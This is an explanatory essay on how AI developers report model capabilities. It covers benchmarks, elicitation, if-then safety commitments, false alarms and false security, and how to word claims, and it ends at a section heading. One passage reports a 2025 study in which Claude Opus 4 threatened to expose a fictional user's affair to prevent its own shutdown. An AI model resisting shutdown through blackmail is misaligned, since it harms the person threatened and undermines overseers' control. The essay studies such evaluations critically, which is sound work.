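# Accurate Reporting of AI Capabilities: Its Role in Safety and in Spotting Warning Signs

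## What a capability report is and who relies on it

A capability report is a developer's account of what its artificial intelligence (AI) system can and cannot do, how the developer found out, and what risks follow. Large developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish these reports regularly. They are needed because a large language model's abilities come from training on very large amounts of data, not from engineers writing them in line by line, so even the people who built the model have to test it to learn what it can do. Outsiders see only the finished product, usually with restrictions on it, and depend on what the developer publishes for the rest.

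### The basic terms

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can troubleshoot laboratory work. It collects 100 questions, each describing a failed biology experiment and asking for the most likely cause of the failure, and the model answers 60 correctly. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks like this one, with a fixed way of scoring them. When the developer publishes the result, it makes a *capability claim*, which is a statement that a given AI system can or cannot do a given kind of task under stated conditions. For example, the developer might write, "The model correctly answered 60 of 100 troubleshooting questions, with one attempt at each and no internet access." "The model is good at biology" hardly qualifies as a capability claim because it leaves out the task and the conditions.

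OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark of questions about laboratory procedures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, points out that OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores on the new version can't be compared with scores on the old one.

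Help with troubleshooting failed experiments is useful to any biology student, but it would also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. So the same 100 questions can form part of a *dangerous capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model could help cause serious harm.

The score of 60 depends on how hard the developer tried. With clearer instructions, several attempts per question and a search tool, the same model might reach 80. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the best a model can do in a test, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. When the concern is misuse, the higher score usually matters more, because people with bad intentions will also try more than once. A score can also be too high, if the training data contained similar questions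 and the model is repeating answers it could not have worked out. Holden Karnofsky warns of both problems in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

*Safeguards* are measures that limit what a model will do for users, such as trained refusals and filters. If the developer leaves them on during the test, the model may decline to answer 30 of the 100 questions, and the score then reflects the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

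Finally, a *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or stop. Developers seldom express it as a test score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A test score alone cannot show whether a system has reached that threshold, so the report should include both the score and the argument connecting it to the threshold.

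### From model cards to risk reports

These documents were short at first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Makers of electronic components already shipped datasheets with their products, but machine learning had no equivalent, and serious errors came to light only once a system was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators went on to show disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

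The proposed card therefore listed a model's intended uses, its unsuitable uses, the test data, and results broken down by groups such as age, sex or skin type. The two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Each did a single job, so the natural question was which people it did that job badly for.

Developers now publish "model cards" or "system cards" for general-purpose models that write software, search the web and discuss virology, though the original format has changed more than the name. McCaslin and colleagues call all of these *model reports*. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 of them and found that the system cards in the collection averaged about 30,700 words. They also found that companies often run different tests, and that even when companies use the same benchmark, their settings may differ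 too much for a direct comparison. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted readers to be able to compare models before choosing one. Today's reports contain far more evidence but serve that purpose rather poorly.

Developers normally publish a model report when they release a model, but they use models internally before release, and some models are never released. *Risk reports* address this gap. Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the state of risk in summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and began a regular series in February 2026 with its *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026). The company describes the new document as a risk assessment of its activities as a whole. It covers models used only internally, assesses safeguards together with capabilities, and gives an overall judgement on each category of catastrophic risk. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must publish such a report every three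 to six months. The report must cover internal models if they could pose significantly greater risks than those already covered, either from automated research or from misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows why the wider scope matters. It covered an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described the system as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release, yet used it heavily for coding and other work. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A reader who followed only the reports that accompany releases could easily have missed Model 2.

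### Who acts on the reports

The developer is usually the first to act on a capability report. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as able to help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. It matches that finding with the same expanded biological protections it had applied to two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

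Customers can also use the same card to decide what to let the model do. A firm that wants to build an automated assistant on Opus 5.5 can learn that the model, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. The firm can consider this before giving the assistant access to its files. There is some evidence that users respond to documentation in general. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models.

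Governments use the reports as evidence of how much intervention the technology needs. McCaslin and colleagues argue that officials and other third parties need thorough documentation to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that assessments of companies' safety policies can help investors gauge their exposure to AI risks and help firms that build on a model see what liabilities they might inherit. Test results that place a model near one of its developer's thresholds are relevant to the same decisions.

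Outside researchers read these reports more sceptically. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the judgement rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Such a review can expose thin evidence, but it is limited by what the report includes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and reviewers in that position have little chance of noticing an experiment that the developer left out.

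Rival developers also rely on capability reports. Mitchell and colleagues expected them to compare results and adjust their own training, which they do, but the comparison now has greater consequences. In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model capable enough to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until the company could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions are met. A competitor that exaggerated its model's abilities could therefore remove a reason for Anthropic to delay.

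### Rules of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y"

Anthropic's promise about competitors is what people in the field call an if-then commitment. A developer says in advance that if a model can do X, protections Y will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are.

In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Under Y, the developer may release the model only in forms from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

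Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. The appeal of such a rule is partly political, because it is acceptable both to people who think dangerous abilities are imminent and to people who think they will never arrive, since the sceptics expect it to require little beyond testing.

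The drawback of this compromise is that it depends entirely on noticing X. The most direct test would be to give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes alternatives. Researchers can give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless organism. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model and turn the transcripts into test questions. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the most common approach when he wrote the paper.

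The 100 troubleshooting questions are one of the tests that take few resources to run. If the model does badly on them, the developer can argue that it would be a poor substitute for an expert adviser. A good score shows much less, because answering the questions is easier than guiding someone through the whole project.

Anthropic (2026) described this difficulty in a post announcing the third version of its policy, writing that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

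If a developer measures X wrongly, the rule can fail without anyone breaking it. Suppose the developer in the running example has promised filters for any model that could guide a novice through making a weapon, and treats a score under 70 as showing that a model cannot do this. It reports a score of 60 and releases the model without filters, but the score would have been 80 if it had put more effort into the test. The developer has kept its promise, yet the model lacks the filters that a more thorough test would have called for. An inflated score also does harm, because it leads to unnecessary restrictions. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that protections begin once tests suggest that a model is close to X. This allows for small errors, but the developer still has to measure how close the model is.

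When protections depend on a finding about what a model can do, they will be in place in time only if the finding is right. This is the main reason safety depends on accurate reporting, though it isn't sufficient, because companies and governments can ignore an accurate report. Developers can avoid some of this dependence by adding protections before they have a clear answer, as Anthropic did when its results were uncertain. But taking this precaution with every model costs money, makes the models less useful, and persuades few others to act. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for action by the rest of the industry.

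Observers disagree about how often people would ignore a clear finding. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a cautious person writing if-then rules in 2020 would have demanded a halt once AI systems showed deceptive behaviour, that this and similar conditions have now been met or nearly met, and that companies should therefore pause. No company signed those rules, so the argument is better evidence that standards have drifted than that companies have broken promises. Mowshowitz expects a company to rewrite or sidestep a threshold that its model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, but he also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their rules miss.

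Companies' commitments leave room for a company to report accurately and in full that its model has crossed a threshold, and then carry on. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stressed that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, even if many readers took it as binding. The 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the ground that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They found a median score of 18% and frequent use of wording such as "may consider" around major steps like pausing development.

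## How a wrong report causes false alarm or false security

People who decide on safeguards can't observe a model's true ability, so they compare the ability the developer reports with the level at which they would act. A wrong report does the most damage when it puts the model on the wrong side of that level.

The developer in the running example adds filters to any model that scores 70 or more on its 100 troubleshooting questions. The true score is what a determined user could get out of the model, and the reported score is what the developer publishes. Each can be either below 70 or at least 70, so there are four combinations.

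| | Reported score below 70 | Reported score 70 or above |
|---|---|---|
| True score below 70 | No filters, and the model doesn't need them | False alarm: filters on a model that doesn't need them |
| True score 70 or above | False security: no filters on a model that needs them | Filters on a model that needs them |

A small error can matter more than a large one. If the threshold for adding filters is 70, and a developer reports a score of 68 when the true score is 72, it releases the model without filters. If it reports 40 when the true score is 60, the error doesn't change the decision. That error may still cause problems later, because the developer believes the model is 30 points below the threshold when it is 10 points below, and may plan its next model accordingly.

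*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of testing AI systems for dangers. The model places dangers on a single scale of severity and gives each system a true level on it. Evaluators test for different levels, and their estimate is the most severe danger that any test detects. The model assumes that a system always fails a test for a danger beyond its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The model therefore covers false security but not false alarms.

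In this model, the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold depends on how far past it the system is and how sensitive the tests are in that range. If the sensitivity is a constant k and the system is a distance d past the threshold, the chance is 1 − e^(−kd). This chance is zero at the moment of crossing and rises more slowly with weak tests, so weak tests delay detection. Suppose good tests have a 90% chance of catching a system at some distance past the threshold, and weak tests have a 30% chance at the same distance. The system would have to go about six and a half times as far past the threshold before the weak tests also had a 90% chance. Bova and colleagues attribute such failures to uncertainty about how AI abilities will develop and to competition between developers.

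### Pressure in both directions

Competition pushes different claims in different directions. A developer wants customers and investors to believe that its model is very capable. But it also has reasons to find that the model falls short of its capability thresholds, because crossing one can mean paying for safeguards, refusing more requests or delaying a release.

When an ability is both useful and dangerous, the two pressures apply to the same skill. The developer in the example might tell pharmaceutical firms that its model answers 80 of the 100 questions with a search tool and several attempts. In its section on biological weapons, it might report the 60 the model answered on one attempt without search. Both numbers would be true, but someone who read only the second would put the model below the threshold.

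Apollo Research, a British nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wrote in January 2024 that evaluations particularly need to be trustworthy when a decision not to deploy a system would be expensive for its developer, who might challenge it in court. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Apollo thought that evaluations could not yet withstand that scrutiny.

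These pressures are a reason to check a claim, but they aren't evidence that anyone has cheated. A team with a weak test will understate a model's abilities even if it has no motive to do so. There are also incentives to exaggerate danger. A warning that a model is dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may please investors, though telling business customers that a product could be catastrophic is unlikely to help sell it. Researchers who want the public to take a risk seriously may be tempted to lead with their most alarming result.

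### False security in numbers

Suppose that, before any testing, experts estimate a 20% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability. The developer's test never flags a safe model, but it misses some dangerous ones. The test doesn't flag the new model, and the developer reports that it found no dangerous ability.

How much a clean test result should reassure us depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of them finds 180 and misses 20. The 800 safe models also get clean results, so 20 of the 820 clean results, or about 2.4%, belong to dangerous models. If weak elicitation means the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, it misses 140, and 140 of the 940 clean results, or about 15%, belong to dangerous models.

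Whether a 15% chance of danger is too high depends on the stakes. Suppose the safeguards cause 1 unit of loss, counting money, delay and reduced usefulness, and prevent 20 units of loss if the model is dangerous. They are then worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. At 2.4%, the figure for the better test, leaving them off carries an expected loss of about 0.5 units, which is less than the loss the safeguards cause. At 15%, the figure for the weaker test, the expected loss is about 3 units. A reader who assumes the developer ran the better test when it ran the weaker one will therefore decide against safeguards that were worth adding, even though the developer's statement was true.

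The developer could prevent this mistake by describing the test well enough for readers to judge how many dangerous models it would miss. Readers who can't tell shouldn't assume that it misses few. Someone who thinks the two tests equally likely should expect the test to miss 40% of dangerous models, which leaves a 9% chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous. In this example, a test has to catch at least 79% of dangerous models to bring that chance below 5%.

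The chance of danger after a clean result also depends on the starting estimate. If experts had put that estimate at 40%, a clean result on even the better test would leave the chance at about 6%. As models become more capable, a clean result on the same test should reassure people less.

In real cases, tests also flag some safe models as dangerous, and nobody knows what share of dangerous models a given test would catch, because evaluators have few confirmed examples to try it on. Occasionally, though, a second team repeats a published test with more effort, and the difference in results gives some idea of how much the first team missed.

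### The retest of Meta's cyber evaluation

In April 2024 a team at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of cybersecurity tests for language models (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024). One part asked models to exploit flaws in small programs written for the purpose. The team reported that no model did very well, and concluded that language models in their present state "aren't likely to disrupt" cyber attack and defence. On one set of problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of a possible 1.00.

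Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested the same model on the same kind of problems with much better elicitation. It scored 0.71 with one attempt at each problem and 1.00 with ten. Extra attempts alone would not have raised the score this much, because the model reached only 0.20 when they gave it twenty attempts under Meta's original procedure.

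A second set of problems showed a smaller gain and an error in the opposite direction. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and reached 0.76 in Google's setup with twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some problems had an easy solution that the designers hadn't intended. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

Meta's low score probably did no harm at the time. Glazunov and Brand thought that such models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. The test always contained a flaw to find, whereas much of the real job is working out where to look. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* states that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but that Meta's reasoning for ruling them out was wrong. The model's true ability was far above its reported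 ability, though both were below the level of danger. The same procedure could have kept producing low scores after a later model crossed that level. Glazunov and Brand warned that limited testing methods might cause people to overlook a breakthrough.

Meta's team underrated a competitor's model, apparently because the team used a procedure that was unlikely to reveal what models could do. A wish to protect its own product is a poor explanation for underrating a rival's.

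Meta's next paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), was more open about the problem. It acknowledged Google's result and listed the lack of extra tools and more elaborate scaffolds among the limitations of its tests. It still rated the risk of autonomous cyberattacks by Meta's Llama 3 models as low, because in 85 runs of a simulated attack the models failed at every attempt to exploit a flaw. A separate trial provided some evidence that the models gave human attackers little help. Among 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, access to the largest Llama 3 model made no statistically significant difference to how much of a hacking challenge they completed.

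Because Wan and colleagues stated this limitation, readers could discount their conclusion about autonomous attacks. They also conceded that skilled users who put in more effort might do better. Anyone can download Llama 3 and equip it with better tools, so the low rating was better evidence about the setup Meta had tested than about what such users could build.

### False alarm in numbers

Testing a model more thoroughly makes researchers less likely to miss a danger, but also more likely to find something alarming to display. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of attempts. In 50 independent attempts, researchers have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of seeing at least one harmful result, and in 100 attempts, about 87%. If they publish a single striking transcript without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the model behaves this way nearly always or one time in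 50.

Whether the success rate for one attempt or for several matters more depends on the danger. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, an attacker who can try 50 times and recognize a success has a 64% chance of getting at least one, so the 2% would be falsely reassuring. The 2% is more relevant to a firm that wants to know how its assistant will handle an ordinary request. The choice can change a published score considerably. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's result on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

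In 2025 an Anthropic study caused an alarm of this kind. The researchers gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. News outlets ran headlines about an AI system that resorted to blackmail, and the finding came up in Congress. According to Transformer, most of the coverage failed to emphasize that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. The model could have accepted being replaced, but Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that when a model found a harmless way to protect itself, the team changed the scenario to close it off. For example, if the model wanted to email the chief executive, they added that he was on a plane.

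The study established that a model would resort to blackmail under certain conditions, but it couldn't determine how often one would do so in normal use. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said that the team had been very clear about this limitation in all its discussion of the work, so much of the false alarm seems to have come from the news coverage. But Lynch had also wanted a demonstration that was "as shockingly harmful as possible", and researchers who try to shock people should expect some of them to miss the caveats.

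### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff raised a false alarm about a mathematical breakthrough. It concerned the many difficult problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had picked out ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made good progress on eleven more. OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that they had been open for decades.

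Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) recounts that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, pointed out that "found solutions" can mean either working out a proof or looking one up.

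Original proofs would have been an early sign that AI could do research on its own, so anyone watching for that sign had reason to take notice of Weil's post. GPT-5's literature search was still valuable, and Bloom described this ability as "already useful and impressive enough".

Some readers then overcorrected. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) treated the blunder as the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The blunder was a good reason to trust OpenAI's announcements less, but poor evidence that the model was weak. Withdrawing a claim removes a piece of evidence, so readers should return to roughly what they believed before they heard the claim.

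About a month later, Sellke and Weil co-wrote a much more careful account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The paper put the solutions that GPT-5 had located in a chapter on literature search, and new work on other Erdős questions in a separate chapter. It reported four new results in mathematics, all modest in scope and obtained with human help. So there was some truth in the idea that GPT-5 could contribute to new mathematics, but Weil had chosen the wrong evidence and greatly overstated it.

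*From Solvers to Research*, a survey published in July 2026, describes a project in which AI screened 700 Erdős problems labelled open and human experts then evaluated its output. The experts counted 13 problems as addressed, five through seemingly new solutions and eight through results already in the literature. The survey cautions against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix proofs with search results and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were really open.

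### Is it all hype?

Episodes like Weil's post support the view that talk of powerful AI is all hype, and there is a reasonable case for it. Companies spend billions on their models and need to raise more, so their announcements are partly advertisements, and outsiders often can't check them. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Without these, Marcus (2026) argued in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, nobody could tell whether the ability extended beyond mathematics. Researchers with nothing to sell also overclaim. Transformer reports that Harry Mayne of Oxford University and his collaborators reviewed 445 AI evaluations and found that papers frequently "make greater claims than the evidence warrants". A sceptic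 can reasonably decide to wait for results that others can verify.

AI has now produced such results in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, and a proof-checking program confirmed it within a day. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many regard as the most important in mathematics, and released the proof in a form a computer can check.

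*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists these achievements alongside some lesser ones. One Erdős problem that AI "solved" in January 2026 turned out to have been a question in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. So the confusion behind Weil's post recurred, but AI disproved the unit-distance conjecture only seven months after the post. Anyone who had concluded from the post that AI couldn't solve open problems was out of date by the following spring.

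Some of the people who confirm these abilities are strongly critical of the companies and have little reason to advertise for them. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on what they called a severe misalignment between the AI industry and their field. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, described it as reflecting many mathematicians' growing alarm. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, reproduced the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In it, the mathematicians still accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

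Sceptics now tend to argue about what the results mean. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. That is a fair point, because solving a problem with expert guidance is different from solving it after a single prompt. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, grant that AI is settling important conjectures but argue that a proof has to give people insight and understanding. Either argument is compatible with the view that the underlying ability is real and has grown very quickly.

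A reader who assumes that companies exaggerate will mark down every ability they report, including dangerous ones, which companies have reasons to understate. Marking down Meta's score of 0.05 would have moved the reader further from the 1.00 that Google's team obtained. It makes more sense to consider for each claim which way the developer would prefer to be wrong and whether anyone else can check it. A reader can accept a computer-checked proof without trusting the company behind it, but needs far more trust to accept a company's statement that its model can't help someone build a weapon.

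### How false alarms weaken the response to a true one

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that an evaluator raises an alarm for 90% of them. If the evaluator also raises an alarm for 5% of the safe models, there will be 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so about 82% of alarms will be right. If the evaluator instead raises an alarm for half of the safe models, there will be 400 false alarms, and only about 31% of alarms will be right. People who have heard many false alarms will reasonably lower their estimate of the chance that an alarm is right from 82% towards 31%.

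The same warning then gets a weaker response. A government that would block a release only if danger were more likely than not would block it at 82% but not at 31%, even if the alarm were true. Even a listener with good reason for distrust should still take smaller precautions, because a 31% chance of danger is far above the 5% at which safeguards were worth adding in the earlier example. In practice, though, people who feel misled may stop listening altogether.

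Tests for deceptive behaviour in AI seem to have suffered in this way. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to the blackmail study by writing that it was easy to steer models towards a "headline-grabbing result". When the UK's AI Security Institute criticized the methods of many such tests in July 2025, Sacks claimed that it had shown that the tests used a flawed methodology. The institute's researchers had noted that their criticisms didn't apply to every study, and they called for more rigorous work because they took the risks seriously.

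The mathematician Ben Green described a similar reaction to warnings that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that people often ask "haven't we heard this before?" or whether it is just hype from the companies. This was his impression rather than a measurement, and people may doubt such warnings for reasons unrelated to earlier false alarms. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger. Green argued that mathematicians were well placed to speak up because they could see how fast AI was progressing without relying on what the companies said.

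## Wording the claim

Much of the confusion over GPT-5 and the Erdős problems came from the words "found solutions". GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions, but the words could also mean that it had produced new proofs. So the first step in writing or judging a capability report is to make sure that each claim could turn out to be false. "Our model has remarkable scientific ability" doesn't qualify, because no test result would contradict it.

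### The parts of a claim

In the running example, the developer wrote that its model correctly answered 60 of 100 troubleshooting questions, with one attempt at each and no internet access. This is a good start, but readers need a few more details to check or use the claim.

Developers often have several versions of a model under one name, so the claim should identify the version. It should describe the task the model actually did. Here the model read descriptions of failed experiments and named a likely cause, which is much narrower than "laboratory troubleshooting". The claim should also state the conditions, including the number of attempts and the tools the model could use.

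The score also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the model lists three possible causes and one of them is right, a lenient marker would accept the answer and a strict one wouldn't. The same answers might score 60 with the strict marker and 75 with the lenient one, so the developer should state the marking rule.

Readers need to know how many tasks the model tried, including the ones it failed, because 60 correct answers would be a respectable result out of 100 questions but a poor one out of 1,000. They also need something to compare the score with, such as a *human baseline*, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test. The description matters because "experts" could mean professors working outside their own subject or technicians who fix problems like those on the test every week.

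The last part is how much people helped. They may choose the problems, write the instructions, give hints, pick the best of several answers or tidy up the result. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explained that the model found the arguments, and that people then prepared the manuscripts with it. Readers could credit the model with the arguments without assuming that it had written the papers alone.

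"Can" and "cannot" claims need different evidence. One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something at least once. The research group Epoch AI makes this point in *About FrontierMath* (2026) by calling AI's contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof". But no number of failures proves that a model can't do something, since a better prompt might succeed. A careful "cannot" claim therefore includes what was tried, for example, "In 200 attempts with a search tool, the model never produced a working protocol."

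### From a narrow result to a broad claim

A developer can get all these details right and still draw too broad a conclusion. To catch this, the Stanford University policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) suggests asking what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

To answer the first question, they distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from a construct, which is an abstract quality such as intelligence. High marks on arithmetic problems are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent, because intelligence involves much more than arithmetic.

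A test has *construct validity* if it measures what people use it to measure. The troubleshooting questions would lack it if a model could guess the right answers from how the questions were phrased. Researchers could check this by giving the questions to good readers who had never worked in a laboratory. If they scored as well as biologists, the test would be measuring reading or test-taking skill.

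Salaudeen and colleagues add four other checks. A test should cover all the relevant cases, agree with established measures of the same thing, and give results that hold in other settings. Its users should also consider what happens when people act on the scores.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply these checks to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only about 65%. In their judgement, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialized science in general, because that would require testing other subjects, such as medicine or engineering, and open-ended questions. It largely fails to support a claim about general graduate-level reasoning, for which the developer would have to show that the scores predict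 performance on very different tasks, such as logical puzzles or philosophical arguments. They describe their ratings as subjective, and someone else might rate the claims slightly differently, though the order of the three is harder to dispute.

Their other example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Solving Olympiad problems does not show that a model reasons like an expert mathematician, which also takes adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. AI has since solved major open problems, which is far better evidence of mathematical ability than any competition score. People who inferred expert ability from Olympiad results alone may have been right about where AI was heading, but their evidence was weak.

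This advice can also lead a developer to say too little. A developer that claimed only what its tests directly measure could report 60 correct answers and never mention weapons, although weapons are the reason for the test. Capability thresholds describe abilities that tests don't measure directly, such as being able to significantly help a novice, so the developer has to make a broad claim at some point. It should state that claim in a separate sentence and give the reasons for believing that the narrow result supports it.

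### Deciding in advance what would count against the claim

A *falsification condition* is a result that would make the developer withdraw its claim. The developer in the example might write, "If this model scores 70 or more with ten attempts and a search tool, we will stop claiming that it can't guide a novice."

The developer should write down the limit before it runs the test. Suppose it waits, and the model scores 72, which is above the limit the developer had in mind. Someone on the team notices that three of the questions are ambiguous and proposes dropping them. Someone else argues that 75 would have been a more sensible limit. Both may be sincere and even correct, but nobody would have looked for these problems if the model had scored 65.

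*Preregistration* means putting the plan in a dated public record before the test begins, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. For a capability test, the plan would include the tasks, the marking rule, the number of attempts and the conclusion the developer will draw from each possible result. Outsiders can then see whether the developer moved the limit afterwards or never published the result.

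Preregistration doesn't improve a weak test, and a developer could cheat by running the test privately before registering it. Models also do things nobody planned for, and a strict plan shouldn't stop a developer from reporting them. The developer can label such findings as unplanned, so readers know to wait for a second test before relying on them. If publishing the questions would let them leak into training data, the developer can keep the questions private and register the rest of the plan.

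Outsiders can provide some of the same protection by choosing the problems. When AI systems began solving scattered Erdős problems, people struggled to tell how significant the problems were or how hard anyone had tried to solve them before. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* addresses this with a fixed set of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A developer tested on that set can't quietly leave out the problems its model got wrong. But the set covers only part of mathematics, because a computer program must be able to check the solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* similarly reported attempts at all ten problems in a challenge written by outside experts.

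### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

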